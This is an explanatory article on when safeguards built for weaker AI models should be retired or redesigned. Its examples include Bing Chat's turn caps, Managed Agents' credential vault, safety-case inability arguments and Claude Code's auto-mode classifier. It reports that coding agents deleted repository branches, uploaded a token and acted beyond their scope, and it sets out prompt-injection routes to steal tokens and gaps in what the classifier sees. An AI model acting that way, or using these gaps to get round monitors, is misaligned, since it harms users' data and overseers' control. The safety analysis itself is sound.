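# When safeguards built for weaker AI models should be retired or redesigned

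## What safeguards assume about the model they were built for

Safeguards are controls that AI developers place on or around a model, such as filters, approval steps and isolated computers. Developers usually design them for one generation of models, based on what those models can and cannot do. A capability jump, which is a large rise in ability from one release to the next, makes some of the designers' assumptions false. The developer then has to decide which safeguards to retire, redesign or leave alone. Engineers and safety researchers disagree about how to decide, partly because the word "safeguard" covers controls that do quite different jobs.

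### The parts of an agent session

A large language model is a program that has learned, from large amounts of text, to predict which words come next. By itself it only produces text, so it needs a harness to act on anything. *Agent Harness Design* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines a harness as the software scaffolding around a model: the loop that calls it, the tools, the guardrails, and the management of its context (the text it can take into account at one time). An agent is a model running in a harness.

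Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and publish the repair. The harness sends the model the request and descriptions of the available tools. It also resends the session history at every turn, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The model answers with a tool call, such as a command to run the project's tests. The harness executes the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching other systems, and returns the result to the model, which generates the next command. This continues until the bug is fixed or the model stops.

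Safeguards sit at several points in the loop. A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests, outputs or actions and flags those that break a rule. One classifier may check the programmer's request and another the model's answers. Before a step that is hard to undo, such as publishing the repair, the harness can pause and show a permission prompt, which requires a person's approval before the step runs. The sandbox is a backstop in case the other safeguards fail. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, typical restrictions include limited network access, limited file permissions and a cap on how long the agent may run unattended.

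### Why improvement is not one argument

Some constraints in a harness make up for weaknesses in the model's performance and have little to do with harm. These can be called compensating components. One example is splitting a long task into short steps. Another is the context reset, which Anthropic added for a model that tended to wrap up early as its context filled. The next model did not need it. Protective safeguards, such as a misuse filter or a sandbox, exist to prevent harm.

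A developer can test whether a compensating component is still needed by removing it and running the same tasks. If the agent does as well or better, the component can go; otherwise, the developer puts it back, having lost only some time. This test works poorly for a misuse filter. The failures a filter guards against are rare, or come from people actively looking for them, so a week without failures after removing it is weak evidence that it is unnecessary. A failure may also harm strangers and be impossible to reverse.

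A model that can stay on track through a long task needs less help with such tasks, but the same skill makes it more useful to an attacker and better at getting around barriers. Greater ability is therefore a reason to drop components that compensate for a model's weaknesses. It can also be a reason to strengthen protective safeguards, unless the model has also become better behaved, which needs separate evidence. Practical advice does not always distinguish between compensating components and protective safeguards. Anthropic's article on harness design recommends pruning "structure or boundaries" by asking "what can I stop doing?", although it also suggests user confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse.

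### Four assumptions, three outcomes

A jump in model capability can make a safeguard useless, counterproductive or inadequate. A useless safeguard addresses a weakness the model no longer has, so it only adds overhead. A counterproductive one leaves people worse off than no safeguard would, because it holds the model back or pushes users into worse habits. An inadequate one addresses a danger that remains but has grown beyond what the safeguard can handle. A safeguard can be both counterproductive and inadequate. Which outcome to expect depends mostly on what the designers assumed about the model.

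Many compensating components assume that *the model cannot do the task alone*. Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, originally confined each agent to a single container, a self-contained computing environment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that earlier models could not reason about several environments at once and choose where to send work. Later models could, and the single container became the limitation, because when it failed, the agent lost its state for every system it was working on. An outdated assumption of this kind tends to show up as lost performance, which developers measure anyway.

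Other safeguards assume that *the model cannot exploit a gap*. A sandbox might block the direct route to the internet but leave open a roundabout one that takes unusual skill to find. The sandbox works until a more capable model can find that route. Ordinary use gives no sign that the sandbox has become inadequate, since most sessions never try the route.

Permission prompts assume that a person will read each one. This is less likely with more capable models, which can ask for approval more often and about harder commands. An agent that works for five minutes may ask a handful of times, while one that works for a day may ask hundreds of times, often about commands the user could not have written. People in that position tend to stop reading. The prompt is then an inadequate check, and it is counterproductive because it still interrupts the work and leaves a record of approvals that nobody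 thought much about.

Filters are built on the assumption that *a rule can separate harmful from harmless requests*. The Frontier Model Forum's account of their limits starts from dual use. The biology that helps a model assist with vaccines could also help someone modify a pathogen, and much the same holds for defending and attacking computer systems. This overlap matters little when a model is too weak to help either side much. As the model gets stronger, each false positive (a harmless item blocked) deprives a legitimate researcher of more help, and each false negative (a harmful item let through) gives an attacker more. Attackers can also split a forbidden task into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. A filter sensitive enough to catch most harmful requests will often refuse harmless ones. So a capability jump can make a filter too strict and too weak at the same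 time, and moving its threshold in either direction makes one problem worse.

Some classifiers depend on the internals of the model they were built for. A linear probe reads a model's activations, the intermediate results of its computation, instead of its text. Developers generally have to retrain probes for each new model version, so a probe can become obsolete even when the new version is no more capable than the old one.

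### The Bing Chat limits

Microsoft's limits on the length of Bing Chat conversations are an early and simple case. Microsoft opened the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, to a limited group of testers in February 2023. After the first seven days, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft had not intended. The company attributed this partly to very long sessions confusing the model about which question it was answering.

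Microsoft then capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, as it announced in a second post headed *The new Bing & Edge*. A turn was one question and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the change to 17 February. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the context. Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority of testers found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

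The limit held for less than a week. Testers asked for longer chats back, and in *The new Bing and Edge* Microsoft raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 per day. It added that internal testing would not typically have turned up such long sessions. Digital Trends reported that the caps rose to 10 and 120 on 8 March. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*, Microsoft tested caps of 20 and 200 in mid-March, made them permanent, and then raised them to 30 and 300 on 1 June. In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) removed the limits on the number and length of conversations for business customers of Copilot for Microsoft 365, its assistant for office software. In the same announcement, it gave those customers priority access to a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo.

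Microsoft made the early increases to Bing's turn limit while the chatbot ran on GPT-4, and its executives credited work on the product. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the company's advertising and web services, called a new version of the chatbot's prompt a prerequisite for raising the limit, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update*. Only the last increase coincided with a new model, and Microsoft did not say that the model was the reason. A safeguard's assumptions concern the whole system, so a developer can make the safeguard obsolete by changing the model's instructions or by replacing the model.

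Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing chat conversations served two purposes. It compensated for a model that lost track of long conversations, and it protected users from hostile or strange replies. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its responsible-AI measures, lists the cap among the mitigations for harm, alongside classifiers. Microsoft first set the cap at a third of the length at which problems had appeared, which was cautious but counterproductive for people who wanted long conversations. It then raised the cap in steps small enough to monitor, and by mid-March had passed the original trouble point of 15 questions. Few protective safeguards can be tested this comfortably, but a chatbot's bad replies are visible at once and users complain about them.

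### The access token in Managed Agents

An agent's credentials are a harder case, because a failure there may be invisible. To work with an outside service such as a code repository, software presents an access token, a string of characters that proves its holder has permission. In the first version of Managed Agents, the code that Claude generated ran in the same container as the credentials. This left an opening for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or a file. The instructions only had to get Claude to read its own environment, where the tokens were. The attacker could then use the tokens to start fresh, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them.

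Anthropic's engineers objected to the obvious remedy of narrow scoping, which means issuing a token that permits very little. They said that "this encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that Claude keeps getting smarter. Suppose a token allows changes to one minor repository and nothing else. If the company's servers automatically run whatever is in that repository, a skilled intruder could plant code there that collects more powerful credentials. The token is safe only if neither the agent nor an attacker directing it can find a route of that sort. The people who scoped the token had to guess whether one could, and their guess may not hold for a new model.

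Anthropic keeps the tokens where the sandbox cannot reach them. For code repositories, the system uses the token once, during sandbox setup, to copy the repository and configure the connection, so the agent can later fetch and publish code without handling the token. For other tools, the credentials stay in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude sends its request to a proxy, an intermediary program that looks up the right credentials and calls the outside service without passing the credentials back. The harness has no access to them either.

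This arrangement assumes much less about the model, because an agent cannot leak or reuse a secret it does not have, however clever it is. The safety of the credentials no longer depends on the agent's lack of skill, though it still depends on the sandbox and the proxy being secure. The agent can also still use the permission without having the token. If it can publish code through the prepared connection, it can publish bad code through it. Narrow permissions are therefore still worth having, to limit what the agent can do during a session.

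Anthropic bases its argument on the system's design and does not report that any theft of tokens prompted the change. The redesign also had other motives. Moving the harness out of the container made the service faster because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use. The median wait for an agent's first output fell by roughly 60%, so a safeguard that relies on a model's weakness can be replaced without reducing performance.

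### Arguments from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Several British industries require one. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments open to an AI developer into four categories. In their illustration, a diamond may be safe from a robber because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service says the diamond is safe (deference to a credible adviser). Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments in that order as systems became more powerful.

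In an inability argument, a developer claims that its model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. Testers list the ways the model might cause one and design proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which any model capable of the real thing could complete. The developer then shows that the model fails these tasks even after extra training to help it succeed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, works out this kind of argument in detail for hacking. Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments "strong" on how soon developers could use them and on how much confidence they could give, but "weak" on scalability. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that the argument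 must show it lacks.

Control arguments also depend on claims about what a model is unable to do. As Clymer and colleagues set them out, they must show, by the same method of testing, that users and models are *incapable* of evading the control measures. Every sandbox and every scoped token relies on such a claim. Moving a token out of reach replaces the broad claim that the agent can do no serious damage with the token with the narrower claim that the agent cannot break out of the sandbox or fool the proxy. The narrower claim is easier to test, but it can also stop being true.

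Clymer and colleagues suggested ways to anticipate the expiry. Developers can test a model on easier versions of a dangerous task to measure how far its abilities are from a dangerous level. Auditors can keep checking the evidence and withdraw approval when it changes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* addressed the same issue with a real example.

The 2026 review examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that such harm would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances), and that tests showed the model lacked at least one. The reviewers pointed out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product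 more useful, so the developer is working to build abilities that would invalidate its own safety case. They wanted the case to state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues added that DeepMind's argument relied on oversight inside Google and arguably amounted to a control argument. A customer who acquires the model does not get that oversight. Barrett and colleagues also judged that inability arguments will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness that an OpenAI agent displayed in a 2026 incident involving the company Hugging Face.

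Developers still use this form of argument. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. By then the model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, scoring too high for them to be informative. Saturated tests cannot show that a model is unable to do the job, though they do not prove that it can. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In its original review, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

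## The case for removing constraints as models improve

Engineers who build agents tend to welcome it when assumptions about a model's limits stop holding. A constraint that exists only because an older model couldn't do something has no benefit once a new model can, and it still restricts the new model. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, Prithvi Rajasekaran (2026) states that each harness component rests on an assumption about something the model cannot manage alone. These assumptions deserve testing because some were wrong from the start and others quickly go out of date. Lance Martin, who wrote Anthropic's article on harness design, wants developers to repeat the tests whenever model capabilities improve sharply.

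Neither expects harnesses to disappear. Rajasekaran argues that the range of useful designs shifts rather than shrinks as models improve, because better models also make harder tasks feasible, and those tasks need new support. With each release, they advise removing whatever no longer helps and seeing what has become possible.

### Anthropic's coding harness from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6

The best-documented case is Rajasekaran's project to build a harness that could create complete web applications without human help. An earlier version, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, used one agent to split a specification into tasks and another to implement them one feature at a time.

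Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared what it treated as its context limit, a behaviour engineers called "context anxiety". Compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier part of a session and continues from the summary, did not fix this. Anthropic therefore used context resets, in which the harness cleared the context completely and started a fresh agent with a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. The resets solved the problem but made every run slower, more complicated and more expensive. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, so Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

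The next harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator wrote the code in "sprints", taking one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and graded each sprint. If any grade fell below a fixed threshold, the generator had to try again. Rajasekaran gave the grading to a separate agent because agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is plainly mediocre. The evaluator needed several rounds of tuning because early versions would find a real fault, dismiss it as minor and approve the work.

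The first trial was a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. Opus 4.5 working alone finished in 20 minutes for $9. The result looked reasonable, but when Rajasekaran tried to play a game, nothing on the screen responded to input. The full harness took six hours and $200. Its game worked, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

The harness cost more than 20 times as much, so there was good reason to simplify it. Rajasekaran first cut it back radically and tried several new ideas at the same time. The new version failed to match the original's performance, and with so much changed at once, it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Rajasekaran then removed one component at a time and checked the effect on the result.

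Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 during this work, and the sprints were removed first because the new model could build coherently for over two hours without them. The planner stayed because, without it, the generator started coding straight from the short request and produced an application with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but it now graded the finished build instead of each sprint. How much it helped depended on the task. Opus 4.5 had worked near the limit of its ability in most builds, and the evaluator caught serious faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could reliably handle many of the same tasks alone, so the evaluator was unnecessary overhead for those, but it was still worth using on the parts of a build that were near the limit of the new model's ability.

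| Task | Model | Harness | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker | Opus 4.5 | Single agent | 20 min | $9 |
| Game maker | Opus 4.5 | Planner, sprints, evaluator | 6 hr | $200 |
| Music program | Opus 4.6 | Planner, evaluator | 3 hr 50 min | $124.70 |

The music program in the last row was a browser tool for composing and mixing songs. The generator built it in three rounds, and the evaluator checked it after each one. The evaluator found in the first check that users could not drag clips along the timeline, and in the second that the record button switched on and off without recording sound. The three checks cost $10.39 and the planner cost 46 cents, so the two components that were kept accounted for less than 9% of the total cost.

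The two harnesses built different applications, so the drop from $200 to $124.70 does not measure what the sprints cost. Rajasekaran gives no figures for Opus 4.6 building the music program with sprints or without a harness, and judged the quality personally. The case is good evidence for a way of working but weaker evidence of how much any one component helped.

### Comparisons that hold something constant

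Martin describes a comparison in which only the model changed. Anthropic tested three models on BrowseComp, which measures how well agents find information on the web. The searches can overflow a model's context, so Anthropic had each model summarise its own history, rather than add the separate retrieval software that developers have commonly assumed agents need to remember what they found. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its budget for summarising, while Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%.

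Martin takes this as a sign that the models got better at choosing what to remember. They presumably also got better at searching, and the scores don't show how much each improvement contributed. Notes that models kept while playing Pokémon are more direct evidence about memory. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had filled 31 files, two of them with nearly identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon, and had only reached the second town. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and ten organised files, one of which listed lessons from its own failures.

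In another BrowseComp test, Anthropic removed a constraint without changing the model. Harnesses usually pass the full output of every tool back through the model's context. When Opus 4.6 was allowed to write code to filter those outputs first, its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6%.

The most careful test comes from outside Anthropic. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) studied agents that enter past data-science competitions, where they train a machine-learning model and submit its predictions. Developers have equipped such agents with search algorithms, memory systems and teams of specialist agents. Brilliantov and colleagues tested these additions on the same model, with the same hardware and time budget.

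Letting the model edit files and run commands directly made by far the largest difference. Earlier designs only asked it for a script, which the harness then ran. Once the model had direct access, no search strategy was significantly better than another, and a single agent working for 24 hours won medals more often than any of them. Extra coordination could lower the medal rate. On a subset of the competitions, the rate fell from 55.7% for the single agent to 33.3% for three agents that worked in parallel and could message each other, largely because they were worse at picking their best submission.

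Brilliantov and colleagues then compared the single agent with four published harnesses. With the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2, the single agent won medals in 62.5% of competitions, against 47.1% for the best of the four. The only exception was the much smaller Gemma 4 31B, with which an elaborate harness did better on average, though the margins of error overlapped. This is roughly what Rajasekaran and Martin would predict. Some of the margins of error are wide, and Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their own agent more than its rivals. The single agent also cost more in model usage, about $12 per run with GLM 5.2 against $2 for one of the elaborate harnesses, because a single long session resends its whole history at every turn.

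The evidence from software engineering is more mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of them in a minimal harness and 63.7% in its developer's own harness, a gap of about 11 points. The gap was about 8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 2 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but it was still around 7 for OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Gaps also tend to narrow anyway as scores approach the maximum.

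Adding to a harness does not reliably improve it. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested one fixed model with 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness on the same 50 bug-fixing tasks. Brilliantov and colleagues report that the later releases brought no statistically significant improvement, although a test of that size could miss a small one.

*HarnessX* (2026) complicates the idea that strong models need little help. Opus 4.6 repeatedly revised other models' harnesses, and success rates rose in 14 of 15 model-benchmark pairings. The weakest model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the largest gain, 44 points on a set of simulated household tasks. But the far stronger GPT-5.4 gained 18 points on SWE-bench Verified, as much as Qwen3.5-9B did there. These figures overstate the gains because they come from the best round of revision. GPT-5.4 peaked at 63.6% and had fallen to 50.9% two rounds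 later. Even so, a harness fitted to a particular strong model seems able to improve its performance, while generic machinery built for weaker models mostly does not. These results fit Rajasekaran's view, that useful harness designs shift as models improve, better than the simpler view that harnesses gradually become unnecessary.

### How a helpful rule turns harmful

Written rules, like software components, can outlive their usefulness. Imran Khan (2025) tested this in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* with three prompts on a standard set of grade-school math word problems. The first gave the model only the question. The second added an instruction to think step by step. The third also required step-by-step work, but described the model as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", told it to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and forbade outside common sense.

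| Model and number of problems | Question only | Step by step | Restrictive rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

The restrictive rules gave the best results on both older models but not on GPT-5. Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion", in which the same rules help weaker models but hinder stronger ones.

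One of the problems GPT-5 got wrong under the restrictive rules describes a $40 shirt on sale at 25% off, with a further 10% off the sale price. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5 correctly answered $27. Under the restrictive rules, it worked out the first discount, reached $30 and stopped. The rules allowed only numbers given in the problem, and GPT-5 treated "the sale price" as a number the problem had not supplied, although it had just calculated that price.

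Khan found that the rules caused two over-literal errors on GPT-4o but were still worth having. With the step-by-step prompt alone, GPT-4o made five errors from misreading a problem or bringing in irrelevant knowledge, and with the rules it made none. GPT-5 made no such errors in the 100-problem sample, which suggests the rules had nothing left to prevent, but they still caused over-literal mistakes. If constraints generally work like this, a developer should expect a constraint's harm to persist after its benefit has gone.

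The study alone does not establish the inversion. The rules' lead on GPT-4o was four problems out of 100, and Khan ran each test only once, so the lead could easily be chance. Their deficit on GPT-5, 31 problems out of 1,317, is harder to dismiss. But GPT-5 scored exactly the same with the rules as with the bare question, so the rules seem to have cancelled the benefit of step-by-step work without making the model worse than it was unaided. It is also unclear which model Khan tested as GPT-5, because the paper gives its version as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", a date about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

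A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every request. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt for Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

One of the deleted rules barred code comments by default and limited any comment to one short line. Anthropic knew that complicated code sometimes needs a longer explanation, but accepted the trade-off because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The replacement rule is to match the style of the surrounding code. The old rules also conflicted with instructions from users and from other files, so a single request might include instructions both to document the work as appropriate and to add no comments. Newer models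 usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to spend effort resolving the conflict. An unchanged score after the cut means that most of the text had become useless for coding, but it does not show that the text was doing damage.

Other old instructions distort the behaviour of newer models. Developers used to write instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" for models that used their tools too little. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which respond more strongly to system prompts, may use the tool too often. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* also warns that, in code review, Opus 5 may take an instruction to "be conservative" literally and report fewer of the bugs it finds.

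### New models that need new constraints

A new model can also require new constraints. The context resets, for example, addressed a weakness that earlier models had not shown. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had never seen a model react to its own context limit before Sonnet 4.5, which it otherwise considered the biggest leap since Sonnet 3.6. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Cognition's engineers put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. They also enabled a context window of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process) but capped use at 200,000. The model then never came near its limit, and it stopped rushing.

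Cognition also tried a removal that failed. Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes for itself without prompting, so Cognition hoped it could take over some of the work of Devin's memory system. But the notes left out important details, and the agent performed worse when it relied on them alone. The later Opus 4.6 did far better at this kind of task. Cognition may have just tried the idea too early, which is a reason to repeat a failed test when the next model arrives.

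In *Better Models*, software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) found an unintended regression while investigating failures in Pi, a coding harness. Pi's editing tool accepts several changes in one call, as a list of entries, each containing the old text and its replacement. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields, such as "requireUnique" or "matchCase", to these entries, and Pi rejected the calls. The edit itself was exactly correct in the cases Ronacher inspected. Older Claude models did not make this mistake.

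The fault appeared only in certain long sessions. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time, but a fresh request to edit a file never triggered the fault. Strict tool invocation eliminated it in his runs. With this setting on, the software that picks tokens blocks any that would break the tool's declared format, so the model cannot write a field that does not exist. Ronacher had been sceptical of such constraints, which can lower the quality of a model's output, but this bug made him considerably less sceptical.

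Ronacher hypothesizes that the newer models were trained inside Claude Code or something like it. Claude Code's editing tool has a simpler format, and the program repairs malformed calls, for instance by discarding unknown fields. A model trained there would be rewarded despite sloppy formatting, so training would do little to correct the habit. If he is right, a component that compensated for model errors in one harness created a weakness that showed up in another. He inferred the leniency from Claude Code's compressed program files, and only Anthropic knows how it trained the models.

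Ronacher's result is evidence against treating a new model as the old one with fewer weaknesses. Opus 4.8 programmed better than its predecessors but used this particular tool less reliably. A developer who had loosened Pi's format checks because the model had improved overall would have done so when they were needed more.

Anthropic's guide for Opus 5 also recommends removing some constraints and adding others. It tells developers to delete instructions to double-check work, and any old harness steps that add separate verification, because the model already verifies its own work and the extra checks only waste tokens. But it says narrow tasks need an explicit scope, because Opus 5 is more inclined to do things nobody asked for. It also suggests a fixed cap on how many subagents (further copies of the model working on parts of a task) Opus 5 may start, because the model hands work to them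 more readily than earlier models did, which can multiply costs.

Some components may never become obsolete, because they do not compensate for a weakness in the model. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, by the developers of a small harness called Simple Strands Agent, gives the example of a model requesting a change to a line of code that occurs in four places. The model may have identified the right one, but the text of the request does not show the harness which it is. A good harness requests more surrounding text instead of guessing, and afterwards shows the model what changed. A smarter model might send clearer requests, but the check takes very little work and prevents damage when a request is unclear. The developers had seen many optimisations for one model become less useful or do harm on the next, and concluded that effort should go into parts like this one. Rajasekaran's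 claim that *every* component encodes an assumption about the model's inability is therefore a little too strong.

### Performance and harm

Nearly all the evidence for removing constraints is about performance, and consists of coding scores, medals, arithmetic and one engineer's opinion of a music program. A mistaken removal in these settings is easy to undo, as Rajasekaran's first radical cut was. None of these experiments removed a misuse filter or a sandbox and measured the consequences.

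Anthropic cut Claude Code's system prompt. It explains that some of the old guidance was so strong because it needed to avoid worst cases, such as the model deleting a user's files. Coding evaluations are a poor test of whether that danger has passed, because such failures could be too rare to affect the scores.

Separate safety testing of Opus 5 suggests that instructions against harm have kept more of their value than instructions about coding. Anthropic found that the model handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai chat service, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than with no system prompt. This was true of both single requests and longer conversations. So even though a developer could delete most of the coding rules for this model with no measurable loss, they would still have a reason to keep the safety rules.

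The advocates of pruning mostly observe this distinction. The article on the shortened system prompt advises against over-constraining the model "except in highly important areas". Martin still sees a place for dedicated tools in some high-stakes actions, although newer options such as auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action, reduce the need for them. In an account for Anthropic, Martin and two other engineers described the redesign of Managed Agents, where doubts about an assumption of this kind led to a stronger barrier around the access tokens rather than the removal of a safeguard.

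## The case for replacing human approval with automated review

Developers drop a context reset when they believe the weakness behind it has gone, but Anthropic does not claim this about the weakness behind permission prompts. Claude Code still sometimes attempts things the user never wanted, and the company keeps an internal log of cases. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a remote code repository. In others, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a live database. Yet according to Anthropic, many of the people approving the agent's actions had stopped looking at them closely.

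The engineers argue that the need for a safeguard can remain after its mechanism stops working. If people no longer read permission prompts, more prompts will not help, and dropping the check would leave no protection against the danger. The developer should find another mechanism that serves the same purpose and switch once tests show that it works better.

Anthropic's replacement for human approval is auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as an optional research preview for customers on the Team plan. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that on 14 August it became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

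### How permission prompts wore out

Under the old default, Claude Code asked for approval before every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) and every change to a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March, reported that users approved 93% of requests. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

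Most commands are routine and deserve approval, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they are willing to say no. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, while they have little reason to object to a command that runs tests.

Users' settings are stronger evidence, because they show people turning off approval prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, a standing instruction to run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% with rules such as one allowing every command that starts with "python". Even the "python" rule permits nearly everything, because Python can run any program the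 agent writes, including one that deletes files.

Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar habits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and some users did so to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative, so closer attention to it would not have helped much. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but its effect depends on what the script contains.

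*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so ignorance of the danger probably doesn't explain it. The sample was not representative, but the results suggest that approval fatigue also affects people who are careful about the rest of their work.

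Sending a tired reviewer more prompts may even make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modelled a reviewer whose attention declines with each request, and found that the safest policy was to request approval for only some of the risky actions. This is a modelling result, not a study of people. If it holds, something other than the reviewer has to choose which actions to send for approval.

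Users who repeatedly approve an agent's actions may not want a machine to decide for them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The case for auto mode therefore has to rest on how well it catches dangerous actions, not on users' approvals.

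### How auto mode reviews an action

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the remote server, selects those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them.

Claude Code first compares the command with the user's rules, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow rule normally lets it run. Auto mode suspends broad allow rules, like the one for "python", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. With a few exceptions, Claude Code can also read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, since the user can inspect the edits later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including the command to delete the branches.

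The classifier is a separate Claude model, originally Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet 5. It reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action by, for example, asserting that the user had implicitly agreed. Anthropic also withholds tool results to defend against prompt injection. The classifier therefore lacks some relevant facts. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up.

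Review has two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. The second stage runs only if that verdict is to block, and the classifier then reasons about the same material before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

In the branch example, auto mode should block the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. A specific instruction would have changed the outcome. Anthropic's configuration guide says that asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites a repository's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

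Hard denials are stricter, because no instruction from the user can override them. The built-in one blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can also add their own.

When auto mode blocks an action, the session continues and Claude receives an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the restriction. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. This limits how long an agent can keep trying variations of a forbidden action. The limit is weaker in unattended runs. Anthropic's March design ended an unattended run at that point, but according to the September documentation, the blocked action fails and the agent keeps working.

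Another safeguard is a probe that scans tool results before they reach the agent and adds a warning if a web page seems to contain planted instructions. To succeed, an attacker has to get past the probe, redirect the agent, and then get the resulting action past a classifier that isn't given the attacker's text.

The classifier also reviews work that the agent delegates to subagents. It checks each task when the agent delegates it because, inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of a user's request and would look fully authorised.

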